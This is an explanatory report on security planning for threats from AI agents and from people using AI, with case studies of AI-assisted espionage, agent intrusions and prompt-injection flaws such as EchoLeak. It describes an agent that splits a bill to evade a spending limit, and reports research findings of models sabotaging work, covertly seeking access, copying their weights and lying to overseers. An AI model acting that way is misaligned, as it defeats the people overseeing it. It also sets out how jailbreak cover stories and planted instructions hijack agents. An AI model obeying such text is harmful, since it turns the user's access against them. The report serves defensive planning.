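# Threats from AI systems themselves and from people using AI, and how to plan security for both

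## Threat models, insiders and four ways AI can be part of an attack

Computer security planning starts from a threat model, which states what an organisation wants to protect, who or what might harm it and how, and what the organisation assumes to be safe. For most of the field's history, the source of harm was a person, or a program doing what a person had written it to do. Organisations now also run AI agents, which are AI models connected to tools that let them take actions such as running code or sending messages. An agent can serve an attacker, fall under an attacker's control, or do damage that nobody asked for. A plan written with human attackers in mind may not cover the last case.

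### Threat modelling and risk

The Threat Modeling Manifesto, a short guide, reduces threat modeling to four questions: what a team is building, what could go wrong with it, what to do about that, and whether the team did a good enough job. Course notes from the University of Wisconsin break the first question into the system's users, active components, data, flow of operations, and trust boundaries. A trust boundary separates parts of a system that deserve different degrees of trust, such as the public internet and a private network. According to teaching material from Tufts University, requests that cross the boundary often need proof of identity and permission, and data that crosses it may need checking or blocking.

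In a threat model for a dental practice with six staff, the assets are the patient records and the bank account. The actors who might harm them include a thief who wants to sell the records, a fraudster with false invoices, a receptionist with a grudge, and a receptionist who is just in a hurry. Their routes are a guessed password, an email, or a laptop left on a train. The trust assumptions are that the accounting software works as its maker describes, the manager is honest, and the backup company looks after its copies. People tend to skip the trust assumptions, but mistakes there do the most harm because people don't monitor what they assume is safe.

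No practice can guard against everything, so planners rank threats by risk, which they usually define as likelihood multiplied by consequence. Suppose a false invoice has a one in ten chance of succeeding in a given year and would cost £20,000. The expected loss is £2,000 a year. If the theft of a patient database has a one in a hundred chance and would cost £500,000, the expected loss is £5,000 a year, so it ranks higher though it is a tenth as likely. The formula is crude because it treats a loss the practice could absorb as equal to one that would close it if the expected losses are the same. The likelihood is also often little better than a guess.

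Likelihood also depends on the number of attempts. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study by the research institute RAND on preventing theft of the learned numbers that make up an AI model, scored the chance that a single operation succeeds and warned that the total chance rises with more attempts. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n. At 10 percent per attempt, the chance of at least one success in twenty attempts is about 88 percent.

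The same arithmetic applies to an AI agent that handles 50,000 messages a year with a one in 100,000 chance of a harmful action on each. If those chances are independent, the chance of at least one harmful action in the year is about 39 percent. Independence is doubtful, though, because copies of one model share its flaws. Security planners call it correlated failure when several safeguards or agents fail together because they share a cause. The expected number of harmful actions is still 0.5 a year, but they may happen all at once.

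### Insiders, witting and unwitting

An outsider has no authorised access and must find a way in. An insider is anyone or anything that has authorised access and could do harm through it, knowingly or not.

Official US definitions of an insider threat include people who don't intend harm. The National Insider Threat Task Force, which the government set up after WikiLeaks released thousands of classified documents, defines the threat as coming from someone who "misuses or betrays, wittingly or unwittingly, his or her authorized access" to government resources. Its fact sheet also describes employees whom an adversary tricks into helping without their knowledge. *Defining Insider Threats*, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, covers malicious, complacent and unintentional acts. *Insider threat*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute NIST, keeps "wittingly or unwittingly" and extends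 the harm from national security to organisations and individuals in general. According to RAND, mistakes and careless habits among insiders without malice account for a large portion of insider risk.

Including unwitting harm in the definition matters for software, because planners can then decide how much access to give a program without first settling whether it can have intentions. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, reduce the idea of an insider threat to two elements: authorised access, and actions that can do damage, whether or not it is intended. An AI agent can meet both. They also point out that most of the US rules refer to "a person", so an AI model fits the reasoning behind the definition but not its wording. To close this gap, they propose extending government insider programmes to AI.

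They go too far in calling the insider risk from AI models "functionally indistinguishable" from the human kind, because the definition of an insider applies to software more easily than the methods of insider programmes do. Those programmes rely on colleagues who notice that something is wrong. RAND cites a US Department of Defense study in which people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest in almost 40 percent of convicted employee exfiltration cases. An AI agent has no colleagues sitting nearby and no personal life that could show signs of trouble.

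### How an agent differs from ordinary software

*SoK*, a survey of attacks on AI agents, describes an agent as working in a loop (Dehghantanha, 2026). The agent plans, selects a tool, uses it, updates its record of the current state, and repeats until it has met the goal, exhausted its budget or refused to continue. Unlike a payroll program, which follows steps that its programmers fixed in advance, the model chooses the particular steps as it goes, partly based on whatever web page, email or document it has just read.

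The agent also holds credentials, such as passwords to databases and access keys for email, payments or cloud services. Because it both chooses its own steps and holds credentials, it can act on a bad choice in the organisation's name. Without credentials, it could only give bad advice. A script may hold the same credentials, but it makes no choices and only repeats the same few actions.

Dehghantanha treats the model as an "untrusted code generator" whose output needs checking before any machine runs it. Yet he also places the model's weights and standing instructions in the trusted computing base, the set of components whose compromise undermines the security of everything else.

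### The four routes

Suppose the dental practice installs an agent that reads the inbox, books appointments and pays small invoices. The practice instructs it to leave any bill over £500 to the manager. AI can now be part of an attack on the practice in four ways, which differ in whose intent is behind the attack and where the AI is.

An AI-enabled attacker is a person or group that uses AI to carry out an attack they intend. The AI is the attacker's tool and is outside the practice, so the practice would face this threat even if it had never bought an agent. A fraudster who once wrote a dozen false invoices by hand can have a model write thousands, each fitted to its target. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo expects AI models to empower "less-resourced adversaries" in particular. In the risk formula, AI-enabled attackers mostly raise the likelihood of attacks already on the list,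 because they can make more and better attempts.

An authorised person can also misuse an organisation's own AI. The intent is the insider's, and the AI follows her instructions as it would any authorised user's. The receptionist with a grudge asks the agent to collect every patient's address and export the file. She could perhaps have copied the records herself, but it would have taken a week of evenings. If the agent can open files that she cannot, she also gains access that nobody meant her to have. The usual remedy is least privilege, which means giving each person or program only the access its task needs.

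A hijacked agent is a trusted AI agent that follows instructions planted by an outsider. For example, an email that looks like a supplier's query may contain text asking the agent to forward patient records. The agent would do so with its own valid credentials. Dehghantanha notes that whoever plants such text need not be a user of the system. A hijacked agent is the software counterpart of the deceived employee on the Task Force's fact sheet. The attack breaks the rule about trust boundaries because the email crosses the boundary as data, but the agent follows the text in it as a command.

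That leaves the AI-originated threat, which is harm from an AI system's own actions that no person directed or intended. Say the manager asks the agent to pay all overdue bills by Friday. One is for £1,900, and the agent pays it in four parts of £475. No outsider planted anything, and no employee asked for a way round the limit. The cause may be misalignment, a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intended. It may also be a habit of reward hacking, which means getting a high score on a task in a way its designers did not intend, or it may be a mistake.

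Pistillo and colleagues list more serious behaviour from research tests, including sabotage, covert attempts to gain wider access and lying to overseers. They caution that such tests do not establish how models behave once deployed. An agent can also harm an organisation other than the one running it. In July 2026, AI agents were the source of an intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

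To classify an incident, an investigator can trace the harmful action back to an instruction and find out who wrote it. A payment made by a hijacked agent looks the same on a bank statement as one made by an agent that acted unprompted, so the investigator needs a record of what the agent had read to tell them apart. An attack can also combine routes, as when an outsider uses one AI model to write the text that steers another.

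### Human attackers in older threat models

The 2024 RAND study shows what careful planners assumed shortly before agents became common. It draws on interviews with 32 experts, from government security staff to engineers at leading AI companies. It lists 38 ways of stealing a model's weights and sorts possible attackers into five categories of "operational capacity", defined by people, time and money.

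| Category | People and time | Budget | Typical actors |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months; also insiders, with fewer resources but more access | Up to $1 million | Criminal groups, disgruntled employees |
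| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, one year | Up to $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | The most capable states, in their top-priority operations |

The list of attackers does not include the model itself. Elsewhere, the study discusses AI as a target for theft, as an aid to attackers writing deceptive emails, as a component that an attacker can trick into running code, and as a tool that screens incoming requests. The insiders in OC3 are employees, and RAND recommends measures suited to employees, such as background checks, repeated screening of staff with access to the weights, and warnings that the organisation will prosecute. These measures depend on the insider having a past to check and fearing prosecution.

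The study deals only with the theft of weights and deliberately leaves out most other harms. But a model that copied its own weights to an outside machine would fall within that scope, and Pistillo and colleagues include attempts of this kind among the behaviours seen in research. Some of the recommended defences would also work against a model. For example, a cap on how fast data can leave a server applies whether a person or a model is sending it.

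Likelihood estimates are harder to apply to AI agents. RAND bases the chance of a successful attack on whether a weakness exists, the attacker's ability to exploit it, and the attacker's willingness to go ahead given the costs and risks. Analysts judge a person's willingness from motive and fear of getting caught, but for an AI agent they need to know its propensity. Propensity is how often a model does a given thing in given conditions, as distinct from whether it can, and analysts can't infer it from a budget or headcount.

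The five categories are still in use. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies them to protecting research know-how. Research on agents also still considers human adversaries. The five classes of adversary in Dehghantanha's survey are outside attackers, providers of malicious content, supply-chain attackers, insiders or developers, and compromised outside services. The survey does not class the agent as an adversary, and it lists the integrity of the agent's behaviour among the assets to protect.

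A planner can list an AI agent as a possible source of harm without believing it hostile, just as the dental practice's list included the hurried receptionist from the start. One could defend leaving the agent out on the grounds that a program that misbehaves without an attacker has a fault, and engineers have long dealt with faults without calling them threats. That reasoning holds for a failing disk, but the agent that split the £1,900 bill looked for another way through when it was blocked. Guarding against this loses some convenience, since it removes access that the agent would mostly have used well. In the dental practice, the £500 rule in the agent's instructions did not stop the four transfers, but a cap on the day's total payments, set at the bank, would have.

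## Human attackers using AI: the espionage campaign run through Claude Code

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, noticed that a group was using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into other organisations' computers. Anthropic spent ten days working out the extent of the operation and banned accounts as it found them. In November it published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), which attributed the operation to a group sponsored by the Chinese state that Anthropic labelled GTG-1002.

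The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful break-ins but did not name the victims. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Attack Reveals New Risks for Industries and Regulators* reports that Anthropic said the victims included no US federal systems.

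### How people and AI divided the work

A human operator entered a target. Software the group had built around Claude then split the job into small technical tasks and gave them to several copies of the model working in parallel. Many of these tasks, such as checking whether a password works, are routine in security testing and looked harmless on their own. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse harmful requests, so the operators also lied to it, saying they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were testing their clients' defences.

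From there Claude surveyed the target's network, looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tested stolen credentials and sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value. It also kept written records, which let operators resume after a break or hand the work to colleagues. People stepped in at a few points to approve the move from surveying to breaking in, the use of stolen credentials to go deeper into a network, and the final choice of what data to take.

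Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work and people 10 to 20 percent. It doesn't say what unit these percentages are in, and the split depends on what is counted. In one example from its report, Claude worked for one to four hours on finding and exploiting a weakness, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the attack. In another, Claude took two to six hours to extract and sort a database, and the operator took five to twenty minutes. By time, the human share in these examples is only about 3 to 5 percent. But the operator made the decisions to attack and to steal in those minutes, so the campaign is not an example of an AI system acting on its own.

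Claude's mistakes slowed the group down. It often overstated its findings and sometimes made things up. It reported credentials that did not work and presented public information as an important discovery. The operators therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

The group mostly used free, widely available security-testing tools. It built its own software to let Claude operate them together, at a peak rate of several requests per second. A defender who had fixed the weaknesses that such tools look for would have been hard to break into this way, no matter how fast the requests came.

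### Doubts about the account

Critics objected that outsiders could not check Anthropic's account. The Express Tribune noted that Anthropic had published a detailed narrative without the supporting technical data, and that it remained unknown which organisations the group had breached and how much data it took. Cybersecurity firms wanted technical indicators, which are traces such as internet addresses that defenders can search for in their own logs.

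The criticism is fair, because the split between human and AI work rests entirely on Anthropic's reading of its own records, and Anthropic published no evidence for blaming the Chinese state. It also has a commercial interest in its conclusion that defenders should use more AI. However, Anthropic said it had notified the affected organisations and shared information with the authorities and industry partners, so some people outside the company have seen more than the public has. Its next large report, in September 2026, did list indicators for several of the groups it described.

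By then, Anthropic was no longer the only source for the general pattern. Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government records* describes the firm Gambit Security's investigation of a theft from Mexican government systems. Over two and a half months, a small group wrote more than 1,000 prompts, which led to more than 5,000 commands. At about five commands per prompt, people were still steering fairly closely. Gambit's director of threat intelligence concluded that AI had let the group work at the speed and scale of a larger crew.

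### What AI does in attacks in late 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, reports that the method of the 2025 campaign has spread to every class of attacker the company investigated. Four of its cases show the range.

| Operators | What their AI agents did | Reported speed or scale |
|---|---|---|
| Spies linked to the Russian state | Ran deceptive email campaigns, sorted stolen data, and reworked malware that security products had recognised | More than 20 organisations targeted |
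| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal extortion group | Searched for exposed credentials, spread through victims' systems and copied data | From one stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours |
| A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | Looked for unknown flaws in security products around the clock | About 50 organisations targeted; more than a dozen possible new flaws in one month |
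| One French-speaking political activist | Surveyed targets, reviewed code and helped develop a new method of attack | About 140,000 records taken from one victim, including people's political opinions |

Attackers now use AI in every technical stage of an attack, from choosing how to break in to sorting the stolen data. In most operations in the report, AI agents carried out or coordinated the attack, while people chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data. In one theft by a ShinyHunters affiliate, agents did nearly all the work of collecting login tokens from more than 40 companies' systems in about 34 hours.

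Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, and it warns that they are not typical misuse. The 832 accounts it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026 give a broader sample. The most common use, found in 67.3 percent of the accounts, was writing malware and other offensive tools, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). Many of these users were therefore not running fleets of AI agents, but Anthropic found that the most dangerous ones stood out more for how they organised agents than for their own technical skill.

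Defenders also have less time. The Deep View's *How Anthropic models made easy prey of 3 enterprises* cites figures from the security company CrowdStrike showing that attackers went after 88 percent of known flaws within two days. The percentage presumably leaves out flaws that nobody attacked, and AI may not be the only reason for the speed.

Anthropic does not say what the operations it describes cost, but some of the attackers paid little or nothing for their AI because they stole other people's access to it. The activist ran the campaign for a month entirely on stolen API keys, the codes that give a program access to a paid AI service. ShinyHunters affiliates took such keys from their victims and used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Using a stolen key also hides the attacker, because the activity appears under the key owner's name.

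Anthropic goes further and says AI has "collapsed" the gap in labour and tools between state-sponsored teams and individuals. It bases this on a judgement of what the same people could have done without AI, which nobody can observe. The judgement is plausible for the activist, who worked alone against political parties, media outlets and their software suppliers. It is less informative about the Russian group, which public reporting links to an experienced espionage team that could mount serious attacks long before it had AI agents.

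### Cathedral's entry into Anthropic's systems

In October 2026 Cathedral, a security startup that four former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency had founded months earlier, disclosed that its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's internal business systems in under 12 hours. Cathedral ran the agents under a programme in which Anthropic invites outsiders to test its systems and report what they find, according to Chowdhary's *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (2026). The two companies disagree about whether Cathedral stayed within the programme's rules.

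The agents got in through weaknesses in software that Anthropic buys from other companies for administration and sales. They reached meeting transcripts, salary and job-offer details, and internal messages about Anthropic's advanced models. Cathedral's draft report presented this as a warning to American companies in general, since flaws in ordinary business software had been enough to endanger one of the most advanced among them.

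Anthropic confirmed the intrusion but said it was limited to part of its sales, personnel and IT systems. *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives the longest version of Anthropic's account. Cathedral accessed some business contact details and basic user account records, but no conversations between customers and Claude, no source code for the AI systems and no model weights. Anthropic says that its monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. It accuses Cathedral of exaggerating the implications for national security, breaking some of the programme's rules and failing to disclose everything it did. Cathedral replies that it kept its data access to the absolute minimum.

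Anthropic also says that Cathedral first spent several days trying to break into Anthropic's own software, and failed. If so, the 12 hours cover only the route that worked. That makes the agents less impressive, but it would reassure few defenders, since an attacker who fails on one route can try a weaker one. Both companies have reasons to slant their accounts. Anthropic has a reputation for safety to protect. Cathedral sells AI security tools, and investors already value it at $1.4 billion, as Tangermann notes in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (2026).

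Alex Stamos, chief information security officer at the AI coding company Cognition, read the draft at the Washington Post's invitation and gave the closest thing to an outside assessment. According to 凤凰网, he thought Cathedral had found significant problems. He said the risk from connected third-party software was a hard problem for everyone, but that Anthropic could have handled it better.

### The theft of personnel records in Taiwan

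Many outlets reported in August 2026, based on research that the security company Dream published on 12 August, that a swarm of open-source AI agents had stolen personnel records from a government in the Asia-Pacific. Dream had found an archive of about 1,400 of the attackers' working documents, according to SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government*. In 12 waves over about four days in early July, up to eight agents at a time mapped 21 connected government systems, broke into 85 employee accounts and copied more than 2,500 personnel records. They also moved into connected organisations, including a nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies, as Lagonsin reports in *Autonomous AI agents hit Asian government in four-day breach* (2026).

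Dream named neither the victim nor the attackers. The Financial Times identified the government as Taiwan's, and Taiwan later confirmed an AI-assisted campaign from overseas without blaming China, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1646*. The confirmation matters because the archive was the attackers' own record, and AI agents can exaggerate their successes, as Claude did in 2025. Sources disagree on how independent the agents were. SecureWorld calls the attack fully autonomous, while Tenable, a security vendor, calls it "near-autonomous" in its blog post *The Agentic AI threat cluster*.

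"Open-source agents" is also only partly right. The attackers organised their agents with two freely available programs, Hermes and OpenClaw, but Exploring ChatGPT, a newsletter, points out that nobody has established which AI model the agents used. The provider of a commercial model might have been able to spot and stop the campaign, but no provider could have done so if the attackers ran a downloaded model on their own machines.

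### What a provider can and cannot stop

A company that runs a model on its own servers sees every request. It can train the model to refuse harmful requests, use automated classifiers to flag suspicious patterns, and ban the accounts behind them. All three measures worked to some extent against the 2025 campaign, but not in time to prevent it. The operators used a cover story to get past Claude's refusals. Anthropic detected the activity once it had gone on long enough to stand out, and banned the accounts after a handful of break-ins.

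Stricter refusals would catch more attackers but also hinder honest security testers, who make many of the same requests. Bans are weak against people who use stolen keys, because the account belongs to a victim and the thief may have other keys.

Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, in the period its September 2026 report covers. It says the models' safeguards make them much less useful for such tasks. That is some evidence that safeguards work, but the attackers in the report did a lot of damage with Anthropic's less capable models, so they may have had little need for the strongest ones. One criminal group did try more than a dozen ways to access an unreleased Claude model, and failed.

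None of these measures restricts people who use open-weight models, which anyone with enough computing power can download and run offline. The developer then sees no requests and has no account to ban. Forkast notes that users can also quickly remove the model's built-in safeguards.

Government testers from Britain and the United States found that the safeguards on Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, blocked neither the writing of attack code nor offensive operations, so there was little for an attacker to remove. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the model was well behind the leading American models at such tasks but ahead of GLM-5.2, a rival open-weight model. It still completed a simulated attack on a network, as reported in TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

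A developer of open-weight models can still limit what a model learns before release. Moonshot did this with K3.1 Pro, the successor to Kimi K3, by removing cyberattack material from its training. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent, according to Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). Kimi K3 had scored 33 percent, so the removal reduced the improvement by only about a sixth, from 57.5 points to 48.

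One likely reason is that the skills overlap. A model that can find and fix faults in large programs has learned much of what it takes to exploit them, and K3.1 Pro is strong at coding. Unlike a trained refusal, the removal leaves no hidden knowledge for a user to unlock. But a user with the weights and suitable data can teach the model what Moonshot left out. Moonshot AI promised in its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* to release the full weights by 4 November 2026, and no developer can take weights back after publishing them.

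### What planners should change

AI-enabled attackers mostly break in by familiar methods. The ShinyHunters affiliates usually started from stolen credentials, and Cathedral's agents started from flaws in suppliers' software. A planner who considers only human attackers using AI can therefore keep most of the existing list of threats, but needs to revise the estimates attached to it.

Speed matters most for detection and response. If an attacker can go from one stolen credential to full control in three hours, an alert sent on Friday evening and read on Monday comes too late to stop the attack. Some responses have to be automatic, such as locking an account that suddenly starts copying thousands of files. Monthly software updates are also too slow for flaws that attackers exploit within two days.

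The number of attempts will rise too, including against organisations that were once too small to be worth the trouble. Suppose the dental practice used to face five serious attempts a year, each with a 2 percent chance of success. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is about 10 percent. With fifty attempts it is about 64 percent, or about 39 percent if the AI's mistakes halve the success rate of each attempt. Real attempts are not independent, because a practice that withstands one automated attack will probably withstand the next one of the same kind. Outcomes are also linked across victims. One group in Anthropic's report found a method that worked against one AI company and tried it on about thirty in four days, so organisations that share a supplier may be breached at the same time.

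An attacker's skill is the hardest estimate to revise. By headcount, the French-speaking activist belongs in one of the two lowest of RAND's five categories of attacker, but Anthropic thinks the campaign would have needed several skilled people a year earlier. It would be prudent to assume that individuals and small groups can now do the technical work of the category above them. Nothing in these cases suggests that a lone attacker with AI can do what the top category can, such as bribe an employee, tamper with a delivery of hardware or draw on years of secret research. Technical skill is also weaker evidence than it used to be of who is behind an attack.

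An organisation that uses a paid AI service has another asset to list, the API key for that service. If the dental practice's agent runs on such a service, a thief with no interest in the practice itself could still use the key to attack other organisations at the practice's expense and in its name. A spending limit on the account would cap the bill, and an alert for unusual use would give the practice a chance to cancel the key before three weeks had passed.

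## Outsiders steering a trusted AI agent: EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Unlike the ShinyHunters affiliates, who needed a stolen credential to get started, an attacker who hijacks an agent can use the access the organisation has already given it. In June 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that would have let a stranger extract a company's confidential data by sending one email.

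### Why a model may follow a stranger's text

EchoLeak relied on prompt injection, the planting of instructions in text that an AI model will read so that the model carries them out. A language model receives a single stream of text containing the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, and any emails or web pages the software has fetched. Nothing in the stream reliably separates commands from material to work on. If a user asks for a summary of an email that contains a request, the model should describe the request rather than carry it out. Models are trained to do this and usually do, but no fixed rule enforces it.

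Attackers once exploited a similar weakness in databases by typing database commands into web forms that asked for a name. Programmers learned to check such fields against a strict format and to send commands separately from the user's input. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, point out that format checks don't reliably prevent prompt injection, because ordinary language has no strict format.

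In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in an email or a public web page that the agent will read, and the user is usually the victim. This differs from jailbreaking, where users themselves try to get a model past its safeguards, as the operators of the 2025 espionage campaign did with their cover story.

### What EchoLeak could have done

Copilot is an AI assistant built into Microsoft's office software. It can search the emails and files its user is allowed to open to answer questions, such as one about a project. Aim's researchers took the position of an outsider who could email an employee but could not ask Copilot anything.

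According to Reddy and Gujral, the researchers' email carried no malware and read like ordinary business correspondence. It could sit in the employee's mailbox until she asked Copilot about something related. Copilot would then fetch the email, along with internal documents, as background for its answer. The text planted in the email led Copilot to include confidential details in the answer, in a form that made the employee's software send them to an outside server when it displayed the answer. The researchers called the attack "zero-click" because the employee did not have to open the email or click on anything, though she did have to use Copilot, which her employer paid for her to use.

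Microsoft had three safeguards against this. A classifier screened incoming text for planted instructions, a filter removed outside links from answers, and a list of approved addresses limited what the software could contact. Aim found a way past all three. The list failed because one of the approved services would relay data to addresses not on it.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that Aim told Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025 and that Microsoft finished fixing it in May. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Customers could not have fixed the flaw themselves, and most presumably didn't know about it until the public disclosure on 11 June.

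The flaw is listed as CVE-2025-32711. Microsoft rated its severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). These scores measure how much harm a flaw could cause and how easily an attacker could exploit it. They don't measure how many attackers will try, so a planner can't use them as the likelihood in the risk formula.

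Microsoft said it knew of no attack on a customer. It ran the servers and could look for traces, so its statement is some evidence that there were none. An employee would have been unlikely to notice an attack, because the planted text also kept Copilot from mentioning the email. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind. It did work on a product in daily use, but the only people known to have used it were the researchers who found it.

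EchoLeak's basic method was already known. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier Copilot flaw, found in February 2024 and fixed that July, in which a planted email also got Copilot to gather data from the inbox, but the user had to click a link to send the data out. The programmer Simon Willison called EchoLeak an extended variant of attacks already seen in "a dozen different products" (Willison (2025)).

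Another variant, ShadowLeak, affected a research agent in ChatGPT that users could connect to their Gmail accounts. OpenAI fixed it in August 2025, and there was no sign of a campaign against users. Stolen data would have left from OpenAI's servers rather than the victim's computer, so an organisation that monitored only its own machines and network might have recorded nothing.

### The confused deputy

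Computer scientists called this kind of failure a "confused deputy" long before language models. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* tells a "nearly true" story about a compiler, a program that translates code, on a computer that many customers shared. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory so that it could keep usage statistics there, but the directory also held the billing records. Customers could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The customer had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the billing records.

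A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks that authority. Hardy's compiler served "two masters", the company and the customer, and could not indicate whose authority it was using for a given action. His remedy was the capability, a token that identifies a file and carries permission to use it. The customer would have had to supply a capability for the output file. He had none for the billing records, so he could not have directed the output there.

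In EchoLeak, Copilot was the deputy. It had the employee's right to read internal files and used it on behalf of an email sender who had no such right. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* quotes Aim's researchers as saying that an "underprivileged email" should not be able to relate to privileged data.

Hardy's remedy is harder to apply to a language model. His compiler's code handled the customer's file name and the company's file name in different places, so a programmer could attach a different permission to each. A model mixes all its text together before it chooses an action. Any permission check therefore has to be in ordinary software around the model, and that software must track where each piece of text came from.

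### Losses in 2026

On 4 May 2026, a user of the social network X got Grok, xAI's chatbot, to order a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet linked to Grok's account. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556*, the user asked Grok to translate a coded message and pass the result to Bankrbot, an automated trading agent. The decoded text was a transfer order, and Bankrbot sent the user 3 billion tokens.

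OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) values the tokens at $150,000 to $200,000 and classes the event as realised harm to property. The user reportedly sold the tokens soon afterwards, but linked funds were later returned or converted, so the final loss may be smaller.

CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* traces the loss to a system that treated public text as authority to spend. Nobody stole a password or key. Grok translated a message on request, which was arguably normal behavior. The loss happened because Bankrbot treated the translation as an order from the wallet's owner. Agents that take instructions from other agents' messages can make the same mistake.

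Attackers can also exploit an agent that does a more routine job. Cline, which makes an AI coding tool, used an agent to sort problem reports from the public. On 9 February 2026 the researcher Adnan Khan published a way to hijack the agent with text planted in the title of a report. Eight days later an unknown attacker used the same flaw to release an unauthorised version of Cline's software, according to Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026).

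The release installed OpenClaw, one of the agent programs that the attackers in Taiwan used, on the computers of people who had not asked for it. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports about 4,000 downloads in eight hours. According to the AI Incident Database, Cline withdrew the release the same day, said that OpenClaw was not malicious, and found no evidence that users' data had been exposed. The attacker could have used the same method to install something more harmful.

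Some attackers now plant text to target any agent that reads it. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to make visiting agents send cryptocurrency payments. Criminals are also developing tools for such attacks, according to *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026).

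### How often the attacks succeed

Attack success rates depend on the model, the attacker's skill and the number of attempts. In a public competition that Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe, 464 people made 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5 to 8.5 percent.

OpenAI's August 2026 tests of its GPT-5.6 models give some idea of how much harder planted text is to resist than a direct attack. The Sol version failed on about 0.05 percent of attacks typed into the chat but on 3.77 percent of those hidden in outside content, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 did better in a web browser, where no attack succeeded in 129 test scenarios. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, the attackers' success rate against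 it was 2.0 percent after 15 attempts, down from 5.5 percent for its predecessor, according to The Decoder.

Attackers who keep trying succeed much more often. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment at Google DeepMind in which 16 AI agents shared notes while searching for text that would hijack a model. The agents had up to 320 attempts at each of 100 scenarios. When they ran on Gemini 4 Argon, the strongest attacking model in the study, they hijacked another copy of the same model in 34 scenarios. They hijacked each of three open-weight models, including Kimi K3, in 99 scenarios.

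Success in 34 percent of scenarios after 320 attempts would mean a rate of only about 0.13 percent per attempt if the attempts were independent. They were not, because the agents could learn from failures. The agents had hijacked Gemini 4 Argon in 13 scenarios after 150 attempts, a rate of about 0.09 percent per attempt. Over the remaining 170 attempts the rate was about 0.16 percent, even though the agents had already hijacked it in the easiest scenarios.

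This test was harsher than most real conditions. Kurakin and colleagues switched off the defences that normally surround the Gemini models. They tried to trigger harmless actions, such as logging a blood pressure reading during a tutoring booking, so a model's training against doing harm gave it little reason to refuse. The attacking agents also received a score after every attempt, whereas someone who emails a dental practice usually hears nothing back. But a patient attacker could practise on a private copy of the same product. In a smaller test with Google's defences switched on, a weaker attacker still hijacked the older Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 attempts.

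OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, and the results since then give planners no reason to count on a solution. It is safer for operators to assume, as Dehghantanha advises, that the model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it.

### An outsider's intent and the agent's access

Security plans that cover AI tend to divide threats into people who use AI and AI systems that misbehave. EchoLeak fits neither half.

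| Case | Whose intent | Whose access |
|---|---|---|
| The 2025 espionage campaign | The operators' | Whatever they stole or broke into |
| EchoLeak | An outsider's | Copilot's, on the employee's behalf |
| The dental practice's agent splitting a £1,900 bill | No person's | The agent's |

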